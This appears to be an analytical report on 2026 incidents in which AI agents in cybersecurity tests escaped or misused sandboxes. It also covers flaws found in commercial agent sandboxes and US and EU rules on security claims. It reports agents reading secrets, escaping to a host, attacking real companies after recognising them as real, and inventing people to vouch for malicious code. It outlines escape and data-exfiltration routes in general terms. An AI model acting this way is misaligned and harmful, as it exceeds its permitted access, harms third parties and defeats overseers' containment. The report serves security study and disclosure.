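The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from the service where OpenAI kept credentials. They also escaped, in the strictest sense, from an Artifactory container to its host through a publicly known flaw in the Linux kernel.

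On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigation turned up OpenAI's Artifactory address. OpenAI disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July.

### "Highly isolated" and "no direct internet access"

In the first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its benchmarks "run in a highly isolated environment". In the same sentence, it disclosed the opening, an internal service through which agents could install packages. A week later, it added that the environment had not given the models direct internet access. In August, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) added that staff had "tested and validated" the sandbox. The table compares these and other statements with the technical report.

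| OpenAI's statement | How accurate it was | What a reader could wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| The environment was "highly isolated" | Too strong, since many agents shared a service with an outside connection | Agents could not reach the internet or each other |
| Network access was limited to installing packages | True of the intention | Something reliably enforced that limit |
| The models had no direct internet access | True | They had no indirect access either |
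| They got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory | True of July | Nobody had seen agents get out through Artifactory before |
| OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally | True of the activity on 19 July | OpenAI noticed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening |
| Staff had tested and validated the sandbox | Impossible to judge without the date and scope of the tests | The tests covered Artifactory after its rebuild |

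"No direct internet access" is the most instructive of these statements because it was accurate but gave a poor idea of the risk. It describes the container's own connections. Whether an agent can get online also depends on every program the container can connect to and what those programs can be tricked into doing. A short statement could have included this, as in this invented example: "Agents have no internet connection of their own. They share a package service that has one, and we rely on it to refuse everything except package requests."

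OpenAI explains that its controls balanced security against usefulness, "based on OpenAI's understanding of the threat at the time". This is a reasonable defence of the original design, because agents needed packages, an internal store was safer than open access to public sites, and nobody can block a flaw they don't know about.

It is a weaker defence of the decision to restart on 7 July, because by then agents had already reached the internet through Artifactory and, separately, taken control of Artifactory itself. ExploitGym also measures how well a model attacks software, and OpenAI ran it with safeguards off. OpenAI therefore should have planned for a skilled attacker inside the sandbox, whatever the agents had done before.

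### Open by mistake and open on purpose

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Claude got online and broke into the systems of three real organisations across six of those runs. The runs involved an environment belonging to Irregular, which tests models for AI developers. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, machines in that environment had an internet connection, so Claude could get online without breaking out of the environment.

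Anthropic's prompt had falsely told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Anthropic thinks this containment claim contributed to the harm, because Claude at first mistook the real systems it found for parts of the exercise. In four runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude attacked the real company. It continued even after recognising that the system was real, so the prompt does not fully explain its behaviour.

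Other developers also disclosed incidents from Irregular's tests. OpenAI says that Irregular told it on 29 July about a similar incident with OpenAI models, which involved neither a zero-day nor a sophisticated escape. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Willison (2026) later noted that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model hacked three companies in May, again in a test run by Irregular. The cause was probably similar. These disclosures should not count as four independent failures, since they may all result from one supplier's mistakes.

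The case of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, is harder to classify. Frontier Security, an American startup testing the model, reported that it broke out of its test environment, and Moonshot did not immediately respond to questions, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chinese Startup Moonshot’s AI Model Breaks Out of Testing Environment, Researchers Say*. *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* (Ticong, 2026) describes a dispute over the model's behaviour and the configuration of the test environment.

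OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) attributes the escape to a configuration flaw and mentions no direct harm, though an AI system wrote that summary. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the sandbox came from UK AISI. The flaw mainly concerns one firm if it was in that firm's settings, but it could affect everyone who uses the same software if it was in the sandbox's defaults.

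UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the institute ran 122 times with internet access deliberately switched on so that agents could download tools. The sandbox did not fail, but in ten runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code. The institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and stopped the tests within about an hour.

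The agents ran in virtual machines, which kept them away from UK AISI's other systems. This is little evidence of the machines' strength, because UK AISI found that no agent had tried to break out. The runs were less well isolated from each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts.

| Case | Who ran the test environment | State of the boundary | Reported outcome |
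|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Broken, through flaws in a shared service | Compromise of parts of Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Misconfigured | Break-ins at three organisations |
| OpenAI's second case | Irregular | Misconfigured | Attack on a real website |
| Meta | Irregular | Misconfigured | Break-in at one company |
| Google | Irregular | Probably misconfigured | Break-ins at three companies |
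| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | Frontier Security | Probably misconfigured, but disputed | Access to GitHub, no direct harm |
| UK AISI | UK AISI | Internet access allowed | 19 unsanctioned actions, no real-world harm found |

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes the same distinctions in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In his view, "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored." That fits the tests at Irregular fairly well, but it is too simple for OpenAI, where an alert on 27 June led staff to the right test and they let it continue.

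### What the developers changed

OpenAI's first measures were drastic. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym and required every workload in the affected research environment to run in a microVM, at first with no outbound network access at all. It also cut those workloads off from Artifactory, which it later removed from the environment. The technical report describes longer-term changes to containment:

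- High-risk or untrusted code from models must run in sandboxes based on virtual machines.
- Two separate sets of network controls apply to that code, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster, so that a failure of one does not open the way out.
- Further controls should stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.
- OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the supporting services that such code can still reach.
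- It is also developing tools that use its own models to test these boundaries regularly.

Virtual machines alone would not have closed the route through Artifactory, so the changes to the network and the shared services matter more here. OpenAI has also improved its wording. It now says that technical controls bar high-risk workloads from "direct or transitive Internet access". "Transitive" means access through another system, which "no direct internet access" did not rule out.

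As an exception to the new rule, high-risk workloads may use a service that supplies cached internet content when a specific workflow needs it. In May, agents had used an earlier service of this kind to set up a relay on Hugging Face's platform. Anyone assessing the new arrangement would want to know which requests the service accepts and whether agents in different runs can use it to leave messages for each other. In August, OpenAI said it had built some of the controls and was still working on others, but it gave no results from attempts to break them.

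In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It now asks outside testers of its pre-release models to check that configuration before every evaluation, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. It also wants prompts to state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment.

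The check before each evaluation is the most direct remedy for what went wrong at Irregular, because somebody tests the claim of "no internet access" on the day. Similarly, METR's Hawk will not start a strict run when a control is missing. UK AISI will instead require testers to justify internet access each time, and it admits that it was too slow to revisit its earlier judgement of the risk as models improved.

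### Why the cases give no failure rate

Six of Anthropic's 141,006 runs (about 1 in 23,500) ended in a break-in at a real organisation. That count excludes any runs in which the connection was open but Claude ignored it or did no harm. UK AISI's ten out of 122 runs (about 1 in 12) come from a single challenge and count what agents did with access they were allowed to have. Neither figure is therefore the rate at which sandboxes fail.

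OpenAI's tens of thousands of runs cannot supply a rate either. The formula for judging a clean record assumes that runs are independent, but these agents shared one package service and told each other what they had found. Once one agent had a way out, hundreds of others could use it, so for this purpose the runs are closer to one trial than to tens of thousands.

The number of disclosures also depends on who looked for incidents. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April and Google's from May, but Anthropic found its cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed nothing. Developers who have not searched, or have not published what they found, are missing from the record.

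Sandboxes that held are missing too, because a failed escape attempt seldom leads to a public report. The closest example is Anthropic's August review of recent internal evaluations of pre-release models. In the evaluations that ran inside its own sandbox software, Anthropic found no case of a model breaking the boundary to reach outside resources. It found that models had used various misconfigurations, but none of these led to a compromise outside the sandbox. Anthropic did not give the number of runs or attempted escapes alongside this finding, so readers cannot calculate from it how often an escape might still occur.

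## Flaws found in commercial agent sandboxes and disputes over what counts as an escape

Throughout 2026, outside researchers reported flaws in the agent sandboxes that companies offer their customers. A disclosed flaw shows that a containment claim failed in a particular version and configuration, but not how often attackers used the flaw. None of the reports below describes an attack on real users. Several of the researchers sell security products, so they benefit if customers distrust the sandboxes they already use. But in many of these cases, the vendor confirmed the flaw by reproducing or repairing it. Researchers and vendors often agreed on what the software did and disagreed only on whether it was an escape.

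### Files that a trusted program later runs

A sandboxed coding agent can usually change files in the project folder but nothing else on the computer. On 20 July 2026 Pillar, which sells software for monitoring such agents, began publishing seven ways around limits like this in Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) sorts the findings into four classes of weakness.

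| Class of weakness | Product | What went wrong | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project files that act as code | Cursor (three findings), Antigravity (one) | A program outside the sandbox ran or obeyed a file the agent had written | Cursor fixed all three, two of them in version 3.0.0; Google accepted its report as valid but downgraded it |
| Rules that list only what to block | Antigravity | The Mac sandbox allowed anything its authors had not thought to forbid | Google accepted the report as valid but downgraded it |
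| Commands judged by name | Codex | A Git command on the "safe" list could do harm when used with certain options | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| Privileged local services | Codex, Cursor, Gemini CLI | The agent could reach Docker's socket and have Docker act for it | Pillar reports a fix, but lists one advisory for the three products |

Cursor's Python extension, for example, is a trusted program that runs outside the sandbox and looks in the project folder for the copy of Python that the project uses. An agent in the sandbox could change that copy without breaking any rule the sandbox enforced, and the extension would then run the changed version outside the sandbox.

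Cohen and colleagues write that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that a trusted program would later use. This clearly describes four of the seven findings. An agent that can reach Docker's socket doesn't need to plant a file, because it can send Docker commands directly, and Antigravity's Mac rules had gaps. NVIDIA's guidance on agent sandboxes recommends blocking writes outside the workspace, because the computer automatically runs some files there. The advice is sound, but it would not have helped with the Python extension, because that file was inside the workspace.

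Google said it downgraded the flaws because they were hard to exploit. An attacker would have to deceive the user or get the user to trust a repository containing hidden instructions. That difficulty is a reason to treat a repair as less urgent, but it has little bearing on whether the sandbox worked, because hostile instructions in a repository are one of the main reasons to sandbox a coding agent. Cohen and colleagues list no fix for either Antigravity flaw.

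### Whether this counts as an escape

The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* calls Pillar's method "the escape that isn't one", and that description is defensible. The sandbox restricted the agent's own process, and the restriction held. A different program did the harm by running a file it should have checked first. It would have run the same file if the user had downloaded it from a stranger, with no agent involved.

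Defining "escape" broadly enough to include every harmful effect of a file the agent wrote also means that no useful coding sandbox can prevent escapes, because people use coding agents to write programs that they then run outside the sandbox. Anthropic's bug bounty terms exclude some of these effects. If a user lets Claude Code edit files without asking, and other software later runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user responsible and does not count the result as a vulnerability.

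The opposing view is that an escape occurs when sandboxed code reaches something the boundary should have blocked, even indirectly. Instructions the agent wrote inside the sandbox run outside it, with access to what the sandbox was supposed to protect, and the user never decided to run them. In the Python case, Cursor was responsible for both the sandbox and the extension that undid it.

A flaw in DeepSeek Harness, another program for running agents, tests the narrow reading. The Hacker News' *DeepSeek Harness Flaw Let AI Agents Disable Their Own File Sandbox* (2026) reports that text supplied by an attacker could push an agent to turn off its own file sandbox without the user's approval. Releases from 0.1.2-alpha.2 onwards contain the fix. Hardly any customer would accept the most literal reading, that nothing escaped because the agent's code is no longer sandboxed once the sandbox is off.

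Most of the disagreement disappears once the developer says what the boundary protects. The Python case does not contradict the weaker claim that the agent's process cannot write outside the project folder, but it is an escape that disproves the stronger claim that the agent cannot run commands on the host without approval. Someone who reads only "sandboxed" will probably assume the stronger claim. The same event in Docker Sandboxes would not break a promise, because Docker warns of it in its manual.

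A sensible rule is to count it as an escape when a program automatically runs the agent's file, unless the developer had excluded that route from the containment claim. A user knowingly running the agent's code is a different case, because no sandbox can undo that choice. A sandbox with one gap of this kind is still different from no sandbox at all, so Cohen and colleagues go too far in saying that an agent that can write the future inputs of other systems "was never sandboxed in the first place".

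### Data that leaves through an approved server

Vercel runs customers' agent code in hosted microVMs and lets customers restrict which addresses the code can contact. Vercel's announcement of this feature gave an example of a sandbox that could reach the company's own services and "nothing else". Vercel's *Sandbox firewall* calls the feature "a critical tool to prevent data exfiltration".

On 12 October 2026 AIR, a security startup, reported a way past Vercel's firewall. According to Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, the flaw involves how servers handle digital certificates. An agent could use it to make an approved server pass data to an attacker's server, without the sandbox ever contacting the attacker. The firewall normally reads only the unencrypted start of a web connection, to see where the connection is going, according to Tuttle (2026)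 in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*. It therefore cannot see what the approved server does afterwards.

AIR's chief technology officer said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to patch the flaw. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment, so this account comes only from AIR. AIR had found no sign that attackers had used the flaw but could not rule it out.

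"Nothing else" was still literally true of the sandbox's own connections, much as "no direct internet access" had been true of OpenAI's test containers. But Vercel had already given up the defence that its wording was literally true. In August, Tuttle, writing for Vercel, put a passage about such cases under the heading "A network bypass can be a sandbox escape". A week later Vercel (2026) opened a two-week contest with up to $1 million for researchers who could break its sandbox, and qualifying results included getting data past the firewall.

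Vercel also says it assumes that code is "fully hostile", has root in the container and full access to the microVM's kernel, and is trying to reach the host or another customer. It does not count leaving the container as a breach if the code stays inside the microVM, because it provides the container for convenience, not security. Few makers of agent runtimes have published anything so close to Microsoft's list of Windows boundaries. AIR's finding is therefore a failure under terms Vercel had published two months earlier, whether or not it is called an escape.

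The contest also produced a more serious result. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that a researcher, Paulos Yibelo, said he had gone from a guest virtual machine to root on the host. On 3 October Vercel's chief executive confirmed a zero-day in KVM, the hypervisor Firecracker depends on. Two days later, Vercel had not published the affected kernel versions or details of a patch. Other companies' microVMs also rely on KVM, and without those details their customers could not tell whether the flaw affected them.

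Shortly before the contest, Vercel's chief technology officer had used an AI model without safeguards to try to break out of the same sandbox. The model studied the guest kernel and wrote its own fuzzer but did not escape. A person then found a way out within weeks, which illustrates that one failed attempt is weak evidence that a sandbox is secure.

Anthropic had encountered the problem of approved destinations earlier. Its agent for office work, Claude Cowork, has to contact Anthropic's service, so the network filter allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that hidden instructions in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. *How we contain Claude across products* says "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated", but later says that Anthropic's own filtering proxy "was the piece that failed". The second description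 is better because the post elsewhere counts egress controls as part of containment.

The fix was to allow only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token. Anthropic's engineers now think of a list of permitted domains as granting access to every function those domains offer. AIR's finding fits that description well.

Researchers reported several other failures in network and credential controls:

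- Claude Code's shell sandbox could connect to hosts that the user had not approved. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions* (2026) dates its notice of the repair to 21 May, a month in which Anthropic's manual still said that data could not reach an attacker's servers. According to VPN Central's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code*, Anthropic issued no dedicated advisory at the time.
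- Anthropic's sandbox software before version 0.0.16 did not properly enforce its network limits when the user had listed no permitted domains, which many users would expect to be the strictest setting.
- Amazon's AgentCore service had a "Sandbox" mode that still allowed lookups of internet addresses, and the security company BeyondTrust used them to send data out. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports that Amazon's documentation now promises only "limited external network access" and mentions the lookups.
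- Docker Sandboxes keeps users' keys on the host, but a malicious agent kit that the user had approved once could send the real keys to an attacker. Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* gives version 0.55.0 as the fix.

A correct description helps customers, though Amazon's change of wording may look like an evasion. A customer who knows that address lookups work can block them elsewhere or keep secrets out of the sandbox.

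### Two findings about Claude Cowork

Cowork runs the code that Claude writes in a virtual machine on the user's own computer. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* tells administrators that the hypervisor isolates this machine from the host and the machine enforces its own network filtering and "per-session user isolation". Anthropic's engineers wrote in the May post on containment that the virtual machine receives the user's chosen workspace and one settings folder, and "nothing else on the host is visible".

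In July 2026 two companies published findings about Cowork, and press reports used the word "escape" for both. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) covers Armadin's finding in the Windows version. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials* covers a finding on Macs by Accomplish AI.

| | Windows (Armadin) | Mac (Accomplish AI) |
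|---|---|---|
| Where the attacker starts | In a program already running on the host | Inside the virtual machine |
| Class of weakness | A service on the host accepted requests without checking them fully | A flaw in the guest's Linux kernel, and a shared folder that exposed the whole host |
| What the attacker reached | Root in the virtual machine, and internet addresses that the filter should have blocked | Files across the Mac, including SSH keys and cloud credentials |
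| Anthropic's reply | Not a security issue, because it needs code already running on the host | Closed as "informative" |
| Fix | None reported | No direct fix; Anthropic made running in the cloud the default |

The Mac finding is an escape by any reasonable definition. Code inside the virtual machine read files on the host that Anthropic had said were not visible to it. Anthropic had also considered this kind of attacker, because its engineers presented the design as protection against Claude itself behaving badly. Anthropic labelled the report "Informative", which bug bounty programmes use for reports that call for no immediate action. Whatever its reasons, the claim that nothing else was visible was false in the configuration that Accomplish tested.

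Running Cowork in the cloud keeps its code off the user's computer, but *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people who still ran it locally remained exposed. Accomplish estimated that the flaw could affect roughly 500,000 of them. SOCRadar, a security vendor, found no confirmed attacks and noted that Accomplish had tested the flaw on its own Mac.

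Armadin's finding is harder to judge. Armadin, which is developing software that simulates attacks, reported it on 20 March, and Anthropic rejected it four days later. The reported attack starts with a program on the user's computer rather than a misbehaving agent. The program has to pass itself off as Anthropic's own software and then send commands into the virtual machine. Anthropic has a strong argument, because a sandbox built to contain an agent doesn't need to block other programs on the computer. Such a program can also already read the user's files and usually connect to the internet.

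Still, malware that gets root in the virtual machine, with the network filter off, gains a good place to hide, since Anthropic tells administrators that their security software cannot see inside. Companies often assume that some program on an employee's computer will become malicious and rely on monitoring to catch it. Armadin advised customers who don't need Cowork to uninstall Claude Desktop, which removes the service.

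The answer therefore depends on the adversary model. Armadin's report shows that the network filter and the separation between sessions both failed against malware on the host in version 1.9255.2.0 of Claude Desktop for Windows. It does not refute claims about containing a hostile agent in the virtual machine. "Full sandbox escape" is a poor summary, because most readers will take it to mean that an agent got out onto the computer. Armadin's code started on the host, so it never needed to escape there, though it did get past restrictions inside the virtual machine.

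### Whether Anthropic had named its adversary

Anthropic's *Using Cowork safely*, as it stood on 10 February 2026, when Cowork ran only on Macs, warned users about prompt injection, untrusted websites and unfamiliar extensions. It did not mention hostile programs already on the computer or state that Cowork's controls do not cover attackers on the host. Anthropic could have settled the argument by pointing to an earlier statement of that limit. The terms for researchers who report flaws may have excluded attackers on the host, but an administrator choosing software would not normally read those terms.

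Anthropic published a fuller account in May, two months after its reply to Armadin. Willison (2026), a programmer who often complains about poor sandbox documentation, called it "a fantastic overview". It lists three sources of risk: misuse by the user, misbehaviour by the model, and external attackers. The last group includes "conventional attacks on the agent's runtime, orchestration layer, or proxy". Malware that sends commands to Cowork's virtual machine could well fit that description, so even the later account does not clearly support Anthropic's position.

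*CVE-2026-7574* describes a flaw in Cowork on Macs, confirmed in versions 1.1348.0 to 1.2278.0. Cowork did not check whether anyone had altered the contents of the virtual machine's disk before starting the machine. An attacker again needs to be running code on the host under the user's account, the condition that ruled out Armadin's report, yet the advisory rates the flaw at 8.7 out of 10. The rating is the advisory's own estimate and does not mean that Anthropic agreed. Because the same condition was treated differently in the two cases, a customer cannot infer from general practice whether attackers on the host are covered.

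gVisor's developers, who also decline to defend against someone who controls the host, say so in their published security model. If Anthropic had done the same before March, Armadin could still have criticised the choice, but it could not have said that a stated boundary had failed.

### Codex and the "default product surface"

OpenAI gave a different reason for rejecting a report about Codex. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme run by the security company TrendAI, passes researchers' findings to vendors and publishes them later. Its *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026), also known as ZDI-26-305, reports that Codex did not properly isolate the environment where it ran JavaScript. If someone used Codex on a repository containing malicious JavaScript, the code could run outside the sandbox with that person's permissions. Like vm2, this was a JavaScript sandbox that failed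 to confine JavaScript code.

The Initiative reported the flaw on 24 February 2026, and by 6 April OpenAI had reproduced the behaviour. A week later OpenAI rejected the report as out of scope for its bug bounty. When the Initiative said it did not accept bounties and asked when a fix would come, OpenAI replied that the flaw was "not in the default Codex product surface". The Initiative published on 28 April with no fix to announce. Its "0Day" label refers to the lack of a fix, although OpenAI had known about the flaw for two months.

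The scope of a bounty determines who gets paid and is not evidence of whether a boundary held. OpenAI's remark about the default product is more relevant, because a flaw in an optional feature does not refute a claim about the default settings. But OpenAI did not identify the affected feature in its recorded replies, and the advisory lists no version or setting, so users could not tell whether they were exposed. The Initiative's only advice was to restrict use of the product, which is far more than most users needed to do if OpenAI was right.

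OpenAI did repair two other Codex flaws that contestants had found for Pwn2Own, the Initiative's hacking competition. Both let an attacker run code with the user's rights after the user opened a malicious folder. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) traces one to the way Codex handled options for Git commands. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) traces the other to configuration files. The Initiative reported both flaws on 2 June and published them on 10 September, after OpenAI had released updates. Neither advisory calls its flaw a sandbox escape, although either flaw could have harmed a user at least as much as the one in April.

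## What regulators have required of security claims

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer regulator in the United States, has acted against several companies over their security claims. A consumer regulator is more interested in what a vendor led its customers to believe than in whether a flaw was an escape, which vendors and researchers can argue about for months.

### How a true statement can deceive

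In a policy statement, the FTC (1983) gave three conditions for deception:

- A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers.
- Those customers are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The matter is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

The FTC does not have to show that a company intended to deceive or that anyone was actually deceived. It judges the overall impression a claim gives, and warns that accurate text further down may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A developer who promises full isolation in a launch post and lists the exceptions in a manual is therefore taking a risk.

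A statement can fail this test even if every word is true. The seller is liable if a significant minority of reasonable customers also take a second, false meaning from it. For Vercel's example of a sandbox that could reach the company's own services and "nothing else", the question would be whether reasonable customers took it to mean that their data could go nowhere else.

The test also protects sellers from far-fetched readings. The FTC's own example is that selling American-made "Danish pastry" is not deceptive, even if a few people think it comes from Denmark. The FTC also generally ignores obvious exaggeration, so Docker's stated goal of "the strongest agent isolation in the market" would probably pass, but "no path back to the host" is specific enough to check. If a seller addresses specialists, the FTC considers what those specialists would understand. That helps a company that sells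 sandboxes to security engineers, but probably not one that offers a coding agent to the general public.

### Evidence has to come first

The FTC (1984) requires sellers to have a "reasonable basis" for every objective claim, stated or implied, before publishing it. The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* describes that basis as "competent and reliable evidence".

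The amount of evidence a company needs depends on its claim. A company that writes "tests prove" must have such tests. If the claim cites no specific evidence, the FTC considers the type of claim and product, the harm a false claim would do, the benefits of a true one, the cost of getting evidence, and how much evidence experts in the field think is reasonable. For a sandbox that runs hostile code beside a customer's passwords, the potential harm is large and a simple escape test costs little, so a developer with only a design document might struggle to defend the word "secure".

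A favourable test after publication does not cure the violation, although the FTC may then decide that a case is not worth bringing. If a company tested its sandbox properly and a zero-day defeated it a year later, the company had a reasonable basis for its original claim but no longer has one for repeating it.

### Oracle's "safe and secure" updates

The FTC's case against Oracle concerned the updates that were supposed to fix the Java sandbox's many flaws, not the flaws themselves. In the update program, Oracle promised users "safe and secure access" to Java content and said their systems would have the latest security improvements.

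According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Oracle Corporation, Complaint*, each update removed only the most recent earlier version of Java. Any older versions stayed on the computer, where attackers could still exploit them, so a user could install every update and remain exposed. Java was on more than 850 million personal computers. The complaint quotes an internal Oracle document that called the update mechanism "not aggressive enough or simply not working". Oracle had a web page warning that old versions were a serious risk, but the page did not explain that updates could leave them behind, and the update screens did not link to it.

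The FTC charged Oracle with failing to disclose this, and did not allege that the promise itself was false. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC and Oracle Reach Settlement Regarding Java Security Updates* (2015) points out that the promise was generally true of the version being installed. But the promise mentioned users' systems, and users wanted a safe computer. The maker of an agent runtime would be in much the same position if it advertised a repaired sandbox while its update left customers' existing sandboxes running the old software.

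### Zoom's "end-to-end" encryption

Zoom advertised "End-to-end encryption for all meetings" on its website, a term that usually means only the people in a conversation can decrypt it. The FTC's *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc., Complaint* alleges that Zoom's servers, some of them in China, held keys that would have let the company see and hear its customers' meetings, except those hosted on customers' own servers.

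According to the complaint, Zoom also said it used 256-bit encryption keys when it used weaker 128-bit ones, and said it stored recordings encrypted once a meeting ended when it first kept them unencrypted for up to 60 days. A separate charge concerned a Mac update whose release notes mentioned only "Minor bug fixes". The update also installed a hidden program that bypassed a protection in Apple's browser and stayed on the computer after the user deleted Zoom.

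In April 2020 Zoom apologised for the confusion. It wrote that it had never intended to deceive customers, but recognised a "discrepancy" between the commonly accepted definition of end-to-end encryption and its own use of the term. This was a significant concession, because the FTC's three conditions for deception do not include intent.

The FTC would find it harder to bring a similar case over "sandboxed" or "isolated". End-to-end encryption has a fairly precise accepted meaning, and Zoom's product did not fit it. "Sandbox" has no such agreed meaning, so the FTC would first have to establish what customers understood by it, perhaps with a survey or expert testimony. A vague term may therefore be legally safer for the seller than a precise one.

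### GoDaddy's round-the-clock security

GoDaddy, which hosts websites for about five million customers, advertised "Award-winning security" and a team "on the job 24/7" to watch for suspicious activity. The FTC's *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc., Complaint* alleges that these statements, though vague, together implied that GoDaddy took reasonable and appropriate measures against intruders. It also alleges that GoDaddy had not taken such measures.

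In September 2020, GoDaddy's main inventory allegedly covered about 15,000 of the roughly 450,000 devices the company eventually identified. Until spring 2020, its system for collecting security logs was allegedly not set up to flag possible intrusions, and staff checked some logs only by hand and irregularly. GoDaddy had also allegedly run one penetration test (an authorised attempt to break in) on each part of its shared hosting since 2015.

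The allegation closest to agent runtimes concerns GoDaddy's boundary between two groups of customers. One group managed their own servers and might neglect to update them. The other, mostly small businesses, shared servers that GoDaddy managed. GoDaddy had linked the two environments through 254 machines that passed traffic in both directions, and more than a third of them ran software with known flaws. In October 2019 an intruder probably got in through the customer-managed servers and crossed into the shared ones. The intruder went unnoticed for six months and took login details for about 28,000 customers. A company that hosts agents for many customers makes a similar promise of separation, often in one word.

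### What the settlements required

All three cases ended in settlements in which the company neither admitted nor denied the allegations, as is usual in such settlements (FTC, *In the Matter of Oracle Corporation, Decision and Order*; *In the Matter of Zoom Video Communications, Inc., Decision and Order*; *In the Matter of GoDaddy Inc., Decision and Order*). The facts above are therefore the FTC's account, not a court's findings, though Zoom's apology supports the main charge against it.

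| | Oracle | Zoom | GoDaddy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement announced | December 2015 | November 2020 | January 2025 |
| Final order | March 2016 | January 2021 | May 2025 |
| What the company must not misrepresent | The security of its consumer software, and how to remove old versions | Its security features, and how well it protects users' information | The security of its hosting, including its use of any particular technique |
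| What it must do | List old versions during updates, explain the risk and help users remove them | Run a security programme, with a penetration test every year | Run a security programme, with daily scans for flaws and a penetration test every year |
| Outside assessments | None | An initial one, then every two years for 20 years | An initial one, then every two years for 20 years |

Oracle paid no fine under its settlement with the FTC. When the FTC announced the settlement, each violation of a final order could bring a fine of up to $16,000.

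The Zoom and GoDaddy orders set strict rules for outside assessors. The FTC must approve the assessor, who may not rely mainly on what the company's managers say. Each report must identify the evidence, explain why it is sufficient and state how many hours each member of the team worked. These rules address much of Shapiro's complaint about evaluators who check only whether the paperwork exists. But after the first report, the company keeps the assessments and gives them to the FTC only if asked. Customers learn less from this arrangement than they could from the published report on Windows 2000.

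These records show which claims the FTC challenged and why, but not how common exaggerated security claims are, because the FTC chooses its cases and seldom announces an investigation into a seller's evidence before finishing it. All three companies had millions of users. A small company could probably overstate how strong its sandbox is for years without attracting the FTC's attention. None of the three cases involved an AI agent, so we can only infer from general rules how they apply to agent runtimes.

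### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

European law regulates the product itself as well as what sellers say about it. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", including software, that are sold or otherwise supplied commercially in the EU. It also aims to help buyers choose products with adequate security and use them safely.

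Manufacturers' first major duty is reporting, which applies from 11 September 2026. They must report two kinds of event to national response teams and the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on these obligations.

| Stage | Flaw that attackers are already using | Severe security incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of learning of it | Within 24 hours of learning of it |
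| Full notification | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available | Within a month |

A flaw that a researcher has only demonstrated does not belong in the first column, so findings like those about Cursor, Codex and Claude Cowork would probably not trigger this duty.

The documentation duties apply later, from 11 December 2027 under the Act as adopted. Manufacturers will have to assess their product's cybersecurity risks and keep that assessment, with test reports, in a technical file for the authorities. Users must receive a description of the product's security properties, the date when security support ends, and a warning about foreseeable uses that could create significant risks. These requirements should produce better information about configuration than many runtime manuals contain now. However, because the test reports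 are kept for the authorities, a buyer may still see a security claim without the evidence for it.

Whether the Act covers a runtime depends mostly on how its developer supplies it. The table applies the Act's introductory explanations to the main ways of supplying a runtime. It is an interpretation of the text, not a ruling on any product.

| Arrangement | Probably covered? |
|---|---|
| A runtime that a company sells, or makes money from, for installation on users' machines | Yes |
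| A hosted sandbox that the same company built and that its installed product needs for one of its functions | Yes, as part of that product |
| A hosted sandbox sold purely as a cloud service | No; a separate EU directive covers cloud providers of medium size and above |
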